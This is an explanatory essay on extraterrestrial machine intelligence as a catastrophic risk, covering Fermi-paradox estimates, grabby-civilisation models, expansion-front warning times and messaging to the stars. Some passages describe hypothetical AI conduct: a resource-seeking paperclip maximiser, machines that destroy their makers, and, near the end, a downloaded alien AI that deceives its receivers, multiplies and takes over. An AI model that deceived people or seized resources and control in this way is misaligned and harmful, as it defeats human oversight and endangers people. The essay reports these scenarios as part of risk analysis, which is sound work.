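# Extraterrestrial artificial intelligence as a catastrophic risk, and whether humanity should send messages to other civilisations

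## Machine intelligence beyond Earth: the question and the concepts it needs

Extraterrestrial intelligence (ETI) is any intelligence of non-human origin beyond Earth, biological or machine, with technology at least at the human level. Nobody has detected one. Several astronomers and philosophers argue that ETI, if it exists, is probably extraterrestrial AI, a machine intelligence built by or descended from a non-human civilisation. Some of them add that it could cut short humanity's future without intending to make contact. Writers on the subject call harm on that scale, including extinction, a global catastrophic risk.

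People can respond by sending messages to the stars, which astronomers call METI (messaging extraterrestrial intelligence), by trying to hide, or by continuing to listen, as in SETI (the search for extraterrestrial intelligence). These choices would increase or reduce some of the threats and leave others unchanged, so it matters which threats are serious.

### What the searches have found

Astronomers have listened for artificial radio signals for more than sixty years. Their largest effort, Breakthrough Listen, began in 2015 with $100 million over ten years. *The First Decade of Breakthrough Listen* (MacMahon and Czech, 2026) describes surveys of well over a thousand nearby stars with large dishes in the United States and Australia. It also describes an automatic search that has run since 2022 on the MeerKAT array in South Africa and has made about 1.2 million usable pointings. One signal,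 from the direction of the nearby star Proxima Centauri, passed every filter the team had at the time. The team then found similar signals recorded while the telescope was pointing elsewhere, and concluded that the source was human technology.

Searches have found few candidate signals from other civilisations. The best known dates from 1977, when an observatory in Ohio recorded a strong narrow-band signal for 72 seconds and an astronomer wrote "Wow!" beside it on the printout. *A Brief-ish History of SETI. Part IX* (Williams, 2026) reports that later searches never detected it again and that nobody has proved a natural cause, although one group attributes it to a cold hydrogen cloud that suddenly brightened.

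The lack of detected signals is weaker evidence than it seems. *Broadband Searches for Extraterrestrial Technological Intelligence* (2026) reports that radio surveys have covered "only a modest percentage" of the few hundred thousand nearby stars worth observing. *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox* (2026) adds that sixty years without a signal is much less puzzling than six thousand would be.

The harder puzzle is why no other civilisation has reached Earth. In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi, at lunch with colleagues in Los Alamos, asked where everybody was. Historians disagree about what he meant, but the question has become known as the Fermi paradox, the tension between the great number and age of the stars and the absence of any sign of other civilisations. Most estimates put the time a civilisation would need to settle the whole galaxy at around ten million years, and the galaxy's oldest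 stars are a thousand times older than that. A single early civilisation that chose to spread should therefore have arrived long ago. Yet *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches* (2026) stresses that nobody ever took over the Earth for their own purposes, since our evolutionary history is intact.

An observation selection effect complicates this last point. We can only observe histories in which observers like us exist, so we were bound to find ourselves on a planet that nobody had taken, no matter how many other planets had been taken.

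Any absence of evidence is also limited in what it can show, because we can observe only our past light cone, which is all the places and times from which light could have reached us by now. If a civilisation 500 million light years away began to expand 100 million years ago, it would exist outside that cone, and neither its light nor its machines could have reached us yet.

Most attempts to resolve the paradox invoke a Great Filter, an idea from the economist Robin Hanson. Dead matter must go through many steps to become a civilisation that spreads between stars, and the near-absence of such civilisations suggests that at least one step is extremely improbable. *Fermi and Lotka* (2018) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's description of the filter as a "probability barrier". Humanity has already passed the filter if it is the origin of life or the jump to complex cells, but has yet to face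 it if it comes after the invention of radio.

### The odds that nobody is there

The usual tool for estimating how many civilisations there should be is the Drake equation, after the astronomer Frank Drake:

N = R × fp × ne × fl × fi × fc × L

In the Drake equation, N is the number of civilisations in the Milky Way that we could detect. R is the number of stars that form each year, fp is the share of them with planets, and ne is the number of habitable planets in each such system. Of those planets, fl is the share on which life appears, fi is the share of these on which life becomes intelligent, and fc is the share of these on which intelligent life becomes detectable. L is the number of years for which a civilisation remains detectable. Astronomers know the first few factors fairly well and the rest hardly at all. Most users of the equation have entered a single best guess for each factor,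 and their answers range from 0.0003 to 100 million civilisations.

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, blame the paradox on those single guesses. In their toy example, the chance of a civilisation at any one star is the product of nine unknown factors, each equally likely to take any value from 0 to 0.2. If every factor is set to its midpoint, 0.1, the chance per star is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then hold about 100 civilisations, and the probability that it holds none is 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. If each factor is instead drawn at random from its range, the galaxy is empty in 21.45% of simulations. The average number of civilisations is still 100, but a few low draws together can make the product so small that the galaxy is likely to be empty.

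For the Drake equation itself, Sandberg and colleagues gave most factors a range of between one and eight powers of ten. They gave the origin of life a much wider spread, with a standard deviation of fifty powers of ten, because nobody knows how hard it is for chemistry to become biology. The resulting N, the number of civilisations per galaxy, has a mean of 27 million and a median of 0.32. They count every outcome below one as being alone, which gives a 52% probability that we are alone in the galaxy and a 38% probability that we are alone in the observable universe.

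Those odds don't take observations of the sky into account. Finding nothing around a thousand stars raises the first figure from 52% to 53%. If one accepts that no civilisation has ever settled our part of the galaxy, it rises to 99.6%, and the figure for the observable universe rises to 85%. Radio silence is therefore much weaker evidence than the untouched Solar System, at least for someone who believes that civilisations can travel between stars and that some would. These observations mostly change the estimate for the origin of life and barely change L. The three therefore think the Great Filter is probably behind us, but this conclusion would fail if biologists narrowed the uncertainty about the early steps to less than about seven orders of magnitude.

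Baak and Snoek (2026), in *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation*, object that the calculation leaves out the one civilisation we know exists, our own. It is usually left out because of a selection effect. We could not have observed our own absence, so our existence is not treated as evidence. Baak and Snoek reply that old evidence still counts. After a coin has landed heads many times in a row, we can still ask how likely that was beforehand if the coin was fair. By the same reasoning, they discard any model in which the expected number of civilisations in the observable universe is below 0.051, because our existence would have had less than a 5% chance under it. When they re-run the calculation, the probability that we are alone in the observable universe falls from 26% to 2.4%, but the probability that we are alone in the galaxy falls only from 48% to 32%.

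The analogy can be disputed, because somebody watching a coin would have been there to see tails, whereas nobody would have been there to see the Earth stay lifeless. The 2.4% also makes it seem more likely than it is that we have company. It is the share of cases in which the *expected* number is below one, and even at an expected number of exactly one, the chance of anyone besides us is only 42%. Even if we accept the whole correction, there is still about one chance in three that the galaxy is otherwise empty.

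### Why the others would probably be machines

The fullest argument that extraterrestrial intelligence, if it exists, would be a machine comes from *Bringing Culture to Cosmos* (Dick, 2003), by a historian of the debate over extraterrestrial life. If intelligence takes about as long to evolve elsewhere as it did here, the first in the galaxy could have appeared four or five billion years ago, so a civilisation picked at random is likely to be far older than ours. Dick then assumes that some civilisations last, and that in those that do, culture overtakes biology as the main source of change. What Dick calls the Intelligence Principle holds that a society that can increase its intelligence will do so, "or fail to do so at its own peril", so this change should be towards greater intelligence. AI is the obvious means, and Dick therefore expects any civilisation that survives its first computers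 by more than about a thousand years to have become a machine civilisation. If civilisations last a billion years and are biological for only the first thousand, then at any given time only one in a million is biological.

Seth Shostak, an astronomer at the SETI Institute in California, reaches the same conclusion from the history of radio. Humans invented radio around 1900 and the computer in 1945. In a conference talk that Wall reported in *Electronic E.T.*, Shostak said it hardly matters whether true thinking machines follow in 2045 or 2250, because either date falls within a few centuries of the moment when a society first becomes detectable by radio. *What ET Will Look Like and Why We Should Care* (Shostak, 2009) calls biological aliens "a very short-lived prey" for SETI. The philosopher Susan Schneider calls the same point the "short window observation", according to Gizmodo.

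In a 2016 essay for Nautilus, Schneider gave further reasons why the machines would think faster and last longer than their makers. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while transistors switch billions of times. A program can also copy itself, keep backups and survive conditions that kill animals, including the long journey between stars. In Scientific American's *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It*, the astrophysicists Martin Rees and Mario Livio note that electronic minds need neither water nor air and may prefer zero gravity. So even if most civilisations remained biological and stayed at home, those that reached us would tend to be machines.

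Every step of this argument generalises from the Earth, and we know of no machine civilisation that has replaced a biological one, here or elsewhere. Dick concedes that the reasoning lacks "the certainty of rigorous deduction" and that social scientists have no accepted theory of how cultures evolve, so the Intelligence Principle remains a plausible assertion. *Broadband Searches* lists two other futures, one in which AI remains the helper of a species that keeps control and one in which the two evolve side by side. Dick thinks moral resistance might slow the shift to machines but expects it to give way in the long run, which is also a guess.

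The one-in-a-million figure deserves particular suspicion because it assumes that machine civilisations last a billion years. If they typically collapse after ten thousand, the same arithmetic makes one civilisation in ten biological. The argument concerns only what an old civilisation would be made of, and does not make it more likely that any civilisation exists.

### Danger without malice

A machine of this kind could be dangerous without hating anyone. Almost any goal, whether calculating, building or keeping a record of its makers, would be easier to achieve with more matter, more energy and security against interference. AI researchers call this instrumental convergence, because very different final goals lead to the same intermediate ones. *Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence* (Turchin and Denkenberger, 2018) uses the standard example, Bostrom's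 paperclip maximiser, an AI whose only aim is to make as many paperclips as possible and to which the Earth is useful as raw material. Schneider, in Nautilus, imagines a galactic version, a superintelligence that turns all the matter within its reach into computing equipment.

Rees and Livio doubt that machines would behave like this. They suggest that aggression and the urge to expand are products of natural selection, and that machines that did not evolve by it might spend a billion years in quiet contemplation. This is a fair answer to the idea of a hostile alien, but a weaker one to instrumental convergence, which requires no inherited aggression, only a goal that more resources would always help achieve. Nobody knows how many goals are like that. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) points out that even gentle aims, such as preserving life or knowledge,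 can make it rational to spread.

The goals of the typical machine may not matter much for an estimate of risk. If 999 machine civilisations stay at home and one expands, the one that expands will fill the space the others left empty, and other civilisations will meet that one. Even a machine whose goals require unlimited matter is no threat to us if it never leaves its own star, unless it can do harm through a signal.

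### Whether AI could be the Great Filter

If AI is dangerous to its makers everywhere, perhaps that explains why we have detected no other civilisations. Garrett (2024) proposes this in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*. The paper argues that AI develops within decades, while a self-sustaining settlement on a second planet takes many decades or centuries. Civilisations therefore develop superintelligence while they still live on one planet, where a war run by machines or an engineered virus can destroy them. Garrett estimates that a technical civilisation lasts 100 to 200 years. With optimistic values for the other factors, the Drake equation reduces to N ≈ 0.01 × L, where N is the number of technical civilisations in the galaxy at any time and L is their lifetime in years. This gives one or two civilisations, so it would be unsurprising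 to find none.

Turchin and Denkenberger say that unfriendly AI cannot explain the Fermi paradox by itself, since an AI that had destroyed its makers could start its own wave of colonisation. A Great Filter has to stop everything that spreads, including machines. It also has to act before a civilisation builds self-replicating probes, which are spacecraft that make copies of themselves from local material. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) argues that a later filter has no bearing on the paradox, because the probes would continue without the civilisation that built them.

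Garrett partly accepts this, saying that post-biological civilisations would be well adapted to space travel and could spread through the galaxy. He takes the absence of any that span whole star systems or galaxies as a further sign that something stops them. But this infers the death of the machines from the same silence that the theory is meant to explain. A nuclear war fought with AI weapons might destroy both parties, but it would have to do so almost without exception. With the optimistic inputs, N ≈ 0.01 × L, which amounts to one new technical civilisation in the galaxy every hundred years, or tens of millions over the period in which Dick thinks intelligence could have existed here. A single surviving AI with a reason to spread would be enough to defeat the explanation. Sandberg and colleagues make the same objection to self-destruction in general, arguing that the paradox would hardly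 shrink even if 99% of civilisations annihilated themselves.

Garrett (2025) has since offered a different explanation, in *Blink and you'll miss it*, that does not require civilisations to die out. He assumes that a civilisation's technology grows exponentially at a rate α and that we can detect it only between a lowest and a highest level, K-min and K-max. The detectable period is then ln(K-max/K-min)/α. If technology improves a millionfold between those levels, the logarithm is about 14. A civilisation that doubles its technical level every five years stays visible for about a century, and one that improves itself at machine speed stays visible for less than twenty years. Civilisations could therefore be numerous and long-lived and we would still hear nothing. This explains the missing radio signals but not the untouched Solar System, which was the harder half of the paradox.

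The case against AI as the filter also has a gap, because an AI that spreads need not be conspicuous. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry* holds that once a civilisation has AI and self-running industry in space, it is hard to explain why it would not send out at least quiet probes or archives. Nobody has searched the Solar System well enough to rule those out, so the evidence excludes at most an AI that came here and rebuilt the Solar System.

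### Turchin and Denkenberger's classification

Turchin and Denkenberger sort the risks by three possible solutions to the Fermi paradox, each with its own dangers. There may be no ETI in our past light cone, there may be ETI there that we have not noticed, or ETI may already be here.

| Where ETI is | What could go wrong | How the two authors rate it |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere in our past light cone | A Great Filter still ahead of us; natural disasters more frequent than our lucky past suggests | The largest risk |
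| In the light cone, at a distance | A wave of expanding machines; a radio message carrying a harmful program; an attack by neighbours who noticed us | The message ranks near the top; the wave has a small yearly probability; an attack that our own transmissions provoke is "minuscule" |
| Already here | Dormant machines waiting for a trigger; a simulation that aliens run and could switch off; open invasion | The simulation ranks near the top; invasion is "minuscule" |

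They conclude that, roughly, the more popular an alien threat is in films and newspapers, the less dangerous it is. They add that most of the factors that determine the risk do not depend on whether the aliens are hostile.

The low ratings rest on timing and distance. If an alien arrival could fall at any point in the Earth's history, the chance that it falls in this century is about one in 40 million. Our radio signals can reach only the nearest few hundred light years in the time that matters, whereas a listener on Earth might pick up a message from a billion light years away. Both arguments are reasonable if civilisations are very rare and scattered at random, as Turchin and Denkenberger assume. They would be much weaker if a probe were already in the Solar System, since it would have no distance to cross and might be waiting for something that humans do.

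The top of the ranking is less secure. They consider an empty sky bad news because it suggests that a "late filter" destroys civilisations at about our stage. This argument relies on the self-indication assumption, the rule that one should favour hypotheses on which more observers like oneself exist. The rule favours a late filter because such a filter lets many civilisations get as far as ours before it stops them. Yet their belief that civilisations are rare comes from Sandberg and colleagues, who concluded that the same silence mainly makes it likelier that life seldom starts, and is "only very weak evidence" about our own extinction. The two groups disagree over whether our existence should count as evidence, a question Baak and Snoek also address.

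The authors rank the risks by judgement and put no probability on any of the three they call the largest. They also assume that superhuman AI is the natural outcome for any civilisation that does not destroy itself, and that self-replicating machines can travel at close to the speed of light.

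## An expanding machine civilisation that reaches the Solar System

If machines can travel as fast as Turchin and Denkenberger assume, a civilisation in another galaxy could end human history, so an estimate of the risk has to include the stars in many millions of galaxies, not just ours. If they can't, only nearby civilisations could reach us.

### Whether machines could cross between galaxies

The standard case that space colonisation is feasible comes from *Eternity in six hours* (2013), by Armstrong and Sandberg of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They asked whether humans could begin to colonise the whole reachable universe without breaking any known law of physics. They assumed that people will eventually be able to copy anything that nature does and automate any task that people can do. Living things reproduce and think, so self-replicating machines and AI should be possible.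 If machines can build more machines, the size of a job is no obstacle.

The plan starts with collecting energy. Machines mine Mercury, launch the material into orbit and turn it into thin mirrors that concentrate sunlight on power stations. Astronomers call such a swarm of collectors a Dyson sphere. Each new collector powers more mining, so the work speeds up exponentially. Armstrong and Sandberg start with one square kilometre of solar panels and assume that a third of the captured sunlight becomes usable power, that a tenth of this power goes into lifting material, and that each batch of rock takes five years to become working collectors. On these assumptions, the machines dismantle Mercury in 31 years and remove most of its mass in the last four.

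The swarm then powers electromagnetic launchers, which fire probes directly at other galaxies. Each probe carries a replicator, which builds copies of itself on arrival. Armstrong and Sandberg give the replicator a mass of 30 grams, partly because an acorn of about one gram contains everything it needs to build a tree and more acorns. The launcher stays behind, so each probe must slow itself down, and most of its mass is rocket fuel for doing so. The probe must also survive collisions with dust. At 99% of light speed, a grain weighing little more than a billionth of a gram strikes with the energy of a grenade. The plan therefore sends 40 probes to each galaxy at that speed, and two at the lower speeds.

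| | 50% of light speed | 80% of light speed | 99% of light speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket for braking | Nuclear fission | Nuclear fusion | Antimatter |
| Mass of each probe | 35 tonnes | 15 tonnes | 5 kg |
| Galaxies within reach | 116 million | 762 million | 4.1 billion |
| Time the swarm needs to power all launches | 30 minutes | 6 hours | 2.3 hours |
| The same with 500-tonne replicators | 938 years | 11,400 years | 4,390 years |

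The 500-tonne replicator comes from a detailed 1980 design, and Armstrong and Sandberg treat it as an upper limit. Even that version needs only a few thousand years of one star's energy output, a short time in the life of a galaxy.

A replicator lands on an asteroid or planet, copies itself, builds its own swarm and launches probes at the surrounding stars. In this model, two or three stages are enough to reach every star that can ever be reached, whereas in older models colonists moved from each star to the next.

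This procedure does not mention inhabitants. If machines followed it in the Solar System, a swarm near Mercury's orbit that caught most of the Sun's light would leave the Earth dark and frozen within a few decades of their landing.

Armstrong and Sandberg consider rocket efficiency and dust the most vulnerable parts of the design. They warn that ten times as many large dust grains would make it hard to travel beyond our local group of galaxies. But their formula gives a milder result, because the number of probes needed rises exponentially with distance. With ten times the dust, the farthest galaxies would each need hundreds of trillions of probes, but a galaxy 300 million light years away would still need only two or three. A more basic doubt is that nobody has built a machine that copies itself from raw rock, let alone one that still works after a billion-year flight.

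If humans could send probes to other galaxies, other civilisations could already have sent probes to ours. Armstrong and Sandberg calculated that probes launched two billion years ago at half the speed of light could have reached us by now from about 2.6 million galaxies. For probes launched five billion years ago at 99% of light speed, the number is 388 million.

They also argue that restraint is hard to maintain, since a single dissenting group could start expanding, and a civilisation with no wish to expand might do so anyway to stop others from expanding first. The physicist S. Jay Olson points out in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization* (2016) that even if advanced aliens tend to be "monks who have forsaken all worldly gain", one carelessly designed AI could start an expansion that none of them wanted.

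### Why our own date might be evidence

Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) argue in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* that the date of our own appearance is evidence that at least one other civilisation has begun expanding through space. Their model describes "grabby" civilisations, which expand in all directions at a common speed, visibly change the space they occupy, and hold it until another grabby civilisation displaces them. A civilisation like ours, which finds itself in unoccupied space, cannot arise inside that volume.

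The model has three parameters: how often grabby civilisations originate, how steeply their chance of originating rises with time, and how fast they expand. Hanson and colleagues estimate each from something we can observe.

The steepness comes from an idea that the physicist Brandon Carter published in 1983. Suppose that life must pass through several hard steps to become a civilisation, each so improbable that the average wait for it is far longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing one such step within a time T is then roughly T/a, where a is the average wait. For n hard steps in sequence the chance becomes

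P ≈ Tⁿ / (n! × a₁ × a₂ × … × aₙ)

so it grows as the n-th power of the available time. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable for twice as long has 64 times the chance. Cancer researchers use the same model, because a human cell typically needs six or seven unlikely mutations before it becomes cancerous, and the timing of cancers follows the predicted power law.

Earth's history gives a rough value for n. On the few planets where every step succeeds in time, each step takes the same time on average, however difficult it is, and the time left at the end has the same average length. Earth will be habitable for about 5.4 billion years in total, of which about 1.1 billion remain. Setting 5.4/(n + 1) equal to 1.1 gives n = 3.9. Using the roughly 0.4 billion years before life first appeared instead gives n = 12.5. Hanson and colleagues take 6 as their middle estimate and consider anything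 from 3 to 12 plausible.

This power law suggests that humanity has appeared unusually early. About 95% of stars last longer than the Sun, some of them two thousand times longer. With six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times longer has a million times the chance of producing a civilisation. Nearly all civilisations should therefore appear in the far future, around small, long-lived stars. When Hanson and colleagues add the history of star formation, they find that humanity would be among the first 1% of civilisations if some planets can stay habitable for more than a trillion years and there are at least two hard steps. Even if no planet stays habitable for more than 10 billion years, six hard steps would put us in roughly the first 11%.

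That calculation assumes that early civilisations have no effect on later ones. If grabby civilisations are going to fill the universe within the next few billion years, no new civilisation can arise in empty space after that. The count then excludes the many civilisations that would otherwise have appeared later, which makes the date when humanity appeared typical.

Hanson and colleagues also use the deadline to estimate the rate at which grabby civilisations originate. They treat our date as a random draw from the dates at which such civilisations begin, even though we may never become one. They compare this to judging a strange planet's gravity from how high you could jump, without actually jumping.

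Hanson and colleagues infer how fast grabby civilisations expand from the fact that we see none. When a typical one originates, between a third and a half of the universe is already occupied. If the fronts of these civilisations expanded slowly, at least one would be visible from most of space, usually as a patch much wider than the full Moon. A front that travels almost as fast as its own light can be seen only from a thin shell of space just ahead of it. Nearly everywhere else, either its light has not yet arrived or the front has already passed, leaving no observers like us. Seeing none is therefore strong evidence against speeds below about a third of the speed of light, and Hanson and colleagues conclude that grabby civilisations expand at more than half the speed of light.

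Combining the estimates, they find that grabby civilisations now hold 40 to 50% of the universe and that each will eventually control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. At the density of galaxies they use, neighbouring civilisations would originate very roughly 400 million to 2.5 billion light years apart. Our descendants would meet one of these civilisations in 200 million to 2 billion years if we also expand, or in about twice that time if we don't.

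### Olson's models

Hanson and colleagues describe their model as a variation on earlier work by Olson, which did not depend on hard steps or on a puzzle about when humanity appeared. Olson's *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (2014) models life as spreading through the universe like bubbles in a liquid starting to boil. In this model, civilisations start at random places, grow as spheres and eventually fill all of space. The same mathematics describes certain phase transitions in the early universe.

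Olson (2018), in *Expanding cosmological civilizations on the back of an envelope*, reduced this to a few formulas. One of them leaves out the unknown rate at which such civilisations appear. If h is the share of the universe that they have already filled, and v is their speed as a fraction of the speed of light, the probability that we can see at least one front is

p = 1 − (1 − h)^(1/v³ − 1)

When half the universe is full, this probability is 99% if the fronts move at half the speed of light, 23% if they move at 90% of it, and 2% if they move at 99% of it. A half-full universe is therefore compatible with an empty sky only if the fronts are fast. This supports Hanson and colleagues' claim about speed, and it holds however many steps life needs.

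However, the formula does not determine whether h is a half or zero. In *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations* (2015), Olson concedes that the modelling is consistent both with expanders that we cannot observe and with no expanders at all. Deciding between these possibilities depends largely on whether the earliness argument works.

### Objections to the earliness argument

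Most long-lived stars are red dwarfs, which are small and dim and may be poorly suited to life. Planets in their habitable zones tend to keep one face permanently towards the star, suffer strong flares and lose their atmospheres. If advanced life cannot arise there, most of the civilisations expected to appear after ours never will, and humanity is not early compared with the rest.

Hanson and colleagues reply that the puzzle remains even if small stars are far less suitable for life, and disappears only if they are almost entirely excluded. They add that each obstacle assumes life must follow a path like Earth's, whereas a world covered by ocean would avoid most of them. This is a reasonable answer to any single obstacle, but nobody has yet found life around a red dwarf. The puzzle also weakens quickly under less favourable assumptions. With two hard steps and a limit of 20 billion years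 on habitability, we could be as late as the 12th percentile of arrivals, which is hardly unusual enough to need aliens as an explanation.

Red dwarfs matter much less to Olson's models. In the 2018 paper, Olson compared a universe in which life arises mainly around Sun-like stars with one in which it arises mainly around red dwarfs. The quantity that determines what we should see today differed by less than 1% between the two, because most of the extra opportunities that red dwarfs offer still lie in the future. If red dwarfs are barren, we would therefore lose the main evidence that grabby civilisations exist, but the estimates of how any such civilisations would look would barely change.

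The number of hard steps, n, is also open to dispute. Some of the long waits in Earth's history may have had little to do with luck, because processes such as the build-up of oxygen would be slow on any planet. Hanson and colleagues accept that such delays shorten the time available for the hard steps and lower n. Their two estimates of n already differ by a factor of three.

The deepest disagreement is over how to reason from our own existence. The earliness argument relies on the self-sampling assumption, under which we reason as if we were a random draw from all the civilisations that ever arise in empty space. Turchin and Denkenberger use the self-indication assumption, under which only observers who share exactly our evidence, including the date, count. Civilisations a trillion years from now have different evidence, so their number is irrelevant and our being early is not a puzzle.

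*On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations* (Olson, 2020) shows that the self-indication assumption favours a high rate of civilisations, up to the point where expanders would have left no room for us. If the prior uncertainty about the rate is wide, the probability that at least one expansion front is visible is 1 − v³, where v is the expansion speed as a fraction of the speed of light. This gives 88% at half the speed of light and 3% at 99% of it. The same calculation implies that, on average, half of the universe is already full. Hanson and colleagues arrive at nearly the same share by the rival method. Both results assume that fast expansion is possible and that some civilisations attempt it, which neither method can establish.

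The choice of method has a greater effect on the estimated speed of expansion. Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations*, found that the self-indication assumption weights each possible expansion speed v by 1/v³, because slower expansion leaves more room for civilisations like ours. Someone who initially thought top speeds of 10% and 90% of the speed of light were equally likely would end up 99.9% sure of the lower one.

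A perfect search that found no expanding civilisations would exactly cancel this shift. By Olson and Ord's formula, a search that could detect half of all fronts and found none would reduce the 99.9% to 63%. Someone who accepts the self-indication assumption therefore cannot conclude from an empty sky that expansion is fast, because that evidence only moves their estimate back towards what they believed before. Olson and Ord leave open what fraction of fronts existing surveys should have noticed. As a test of the assumption, they propose that rapid progress towards very fast spacecraft would count against it.

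### How much warning there would be

The speed determines how long we would have between seeing a front and meeting it. Suppose that a front starts at distance D and moves at speed v. Its first light takes D/c to reach us and the front itself takes D/v, so the warning time is

W = D/v − D/c = D × (1/v − 1/c)

Olson notes that by the time the front's first light reaches us, the front has already covered a fraction v/c of the distance. At 0.99c, a front that we see just starting a billion light years away is only 10 million light years from us.

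If a visible front will arrive within the next 1,000 years and we have not yet seen it, its warning time must be under 1,000 years. The formula then limits how far away it can have started. The figures below ignore the expansion of the universe.

| Speed of the front | Warning if it started a billion light years away | Farthest start for an unseen front due within 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5c | 1 billion years | 1,000 light years |
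| 0.9c | 111 million years | 9,000 light years |
| 0.99c | 10 million years | 99,000 light years |

The last distance is about the width of the Milky Way, so a visible front that could surprise us this millennium would have to come from our galaxy or its immediate surroundings. At 0.99c, it would have set out within the past 100,000 years. If such civilisations arise once in a million galaxies over billions of years, the chance that one began expanding so near and so recently is negligible.

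A front starting a billion light years away would have to move within about one part in a million of the speed of light to surprise us. Each kilogram of probe would then carry more than a hundred times the kinetic energy it would have at 0.99c, and dust and braking would be much harder to deal with. Turchin and Denkenberger's claim that a front moving near light speed would give little notice is true on a human timescale only at these extreme speeds.

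All of this assumes that we can see the expansion. Olson's 2014 model distinguishes the first wave of probes, which is too thin to observe, from the later engineering that changes how a galaxy looks. The delay between them shortens the warning by the same amount. If the expansion starts a billion light years away and the delay is 100 million years, the warning at 0.9c falls from 111 million years to 11 million. At 0.99c there is no warning, because the probes arrive some 90 million years before we could see the engineering. If machines can dismantle a planet in decades, such a long delay would be surprising unless it was deliberate.

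An expanding civilisation might hide its expansion. Armstrong and Sandberg think that taking over the cosmos discreetly would be only slightly harder than doing it openly, since we would be unlikely to notice one Dyson sphere in a distant galaxy or the brief flare of a braking probe. If expansion is invisible, we would have no warning, and we could no longer infer from an empty sky that such civilisations expand quickly. Hanson and colleagues accept this. Their argument from how early humanity appeared would still hold as long as we could tell that we were inside an occupied region, and they suggest that astronomers look for faint circular borders on the sky. If we could not tell, machines might already be here, which is a different threat from an approaching front.

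### The chance of an arrival

Turchin and Denkenberger work through an example in which civilisations lie a billion light years apart, their expansion fronts move at half the speed of light, and humanity remains vulnerable for 1,000 years. They put the chance of an arrival in that time at 2 in a million. However, a front would take 2 billion years to cross that distance, and dividing 1,000 years by 2 billion gives a chance of 0.5 in a million. Their figure would follow from a crossing time of 500 million years, the result of multiplying the distance by the speed instead of dividing.

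The model of Hanson and colleagues can be used to check this estimate. In their scenario with six hard steps and the same speed, 1% of grabby civilisations meet another within 19 million years of their origin. If the chance is spread evenly over that time, it is also about 5 in 10 million per 1,000 years. Both sides are travelling in the model, so the chance is about half as large for a civilisation that stays at home. In a second scenario, with a power of 12 and three quarters of the speed of light, a civilisation that stays at home has a chance of about 8 in 10 million per 1,000 years. All these figures are below one in a billion per year.

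Because of the observation selection effect, our survival so far does not independently prove that the rate is low. Turchin and Denkenberger address this with an argument that Bostrom and others made about natural catastrophes. If events that wipe out whole planets were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before the events occurred. Many stars are much older than the Sun, so such events probably happen no more than about once in a billion years in any one place, which agrees with the other estimates.

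Even these small numbers are too high for fronts that we could see. In the scenario where fronts move at half the speed of light, at least three quarters of grabby civilisations can already see another one when they originate. A front that started at a typical distance and was about to reach us would have been visible for hundreds of millions of years. We see none, so the risk from visible fronts this millennium is practically zero. The remaining risk comes from fronts that are invisible or extraordinarily fast, and nobody has a sound estimate of how likely those are.

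### Why neither silence nor signalling would matter

Transmitting or keeping quiet could do very little to affect such a front. Suppose a front travelling at 0.99c will arrive in 1,000 years. It is now 990 light years away, and a message sent today would meet it in about 500 years. The message could not have caused the expansion, which began long before humans had transmitters, and it could hardly make the front arrive sooner, since the front already travels at almost the speed of light. At most, the message would inform the machines that the Solar System is inhabited, and nobody knows whether that would help or harm us.

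Hiding would not help either. Armstrong and Sandberg describe a plan that sends probes to every reachable galaxy and then to nearly every star, because the probes need matter and starlight. Even if we switched off every transmitter on Earth, the Solar System would still have both, including the matter in Mercury.

The model also suggests that there may be few others to hear us. If grabby civilisations develop from quiet ones that last about a million years, Hanson and colleagues calculate that we should expect even one other quiet civilisation to be active in our galaxy today only if fewer than one in ten million ever turn grabby. Anyone who thinks a civilisation is fairly likely to expand should therefore expect a message to nearby stars to reach nobody.

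Searching the sky is the only activity that could make a difference, and only if the civilisation's expanding front is visible. Surveys of distant galaxies would be more useful than listening for radio messages, because the front would appear as a large region of altered galaxies. If the front were moving towards us at 0.9c and was a billion light years away when it emitted the light we detected, our descendants would have 111 million years to prepare. Turchin and Denkenberger suggest that humanity could defend itself by expanding first and using up the raw materials that the arriving machines would need, although they doubt that this would hold off a superior machine for ever.

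## A radio message that carries a harmful program

Radio waves travel faster than any spacecraft, so a civilisation whose machines are still millions of years away could already have sent us a signal. The slower its machines travel, the larger the region its signals have reached but its machines have not.

A harmful program needs an information-rich signal, which *Beyond the Beacon* (Garrett, 2026) defines as one with recoverable structure, data, imagery or machine-readable content. A bare beacon has no content that could do damage. Turchin and Denkenberger rank a message carrying a harmful program among the most serious alien risks.

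### From a television serial to Carrigan's warnings

The idea reached the public in 1961, a year after the first radio search for aliens, when the astrophysicist Fred Hoyle and the writer John Elliot created the BBC serial *A for Andromeda*. In the plot, as Cooper (2026) recounts in *Pluribus and the Alien Trojan Horse*, astronomers receive a message from the Andromeda Galaxy with instructions for building an advanced computer. Once it is running, the computer directs them to create a living being, which it uses to try to take over humanity.

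The roboticist Hans Moravec described a similar danger in his 1988 book *Mind Children*, this time as a real possibility. As Turchin summarises it in *The Global Catastrophic Risks of Finding Extraterrestrial AI Message During SETI*, people download an AI from space because it promises them new opportunities. It deceives them, multiplies, destroys them and uses their planet's resources to send copies of itself to other worlds.

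Richard Carrigan of Fermilab, the American particle physics laboratory, worried about the computers that receive the data. At the time, volunteers were processing radio telescope recordings on millions of home machines. In *The Ultimate Hacker* (2004), he warned that signals might contain harmful information and proposed ways to test the usual reassurance that our peculiar computer code forms an "impenetrable firewall".

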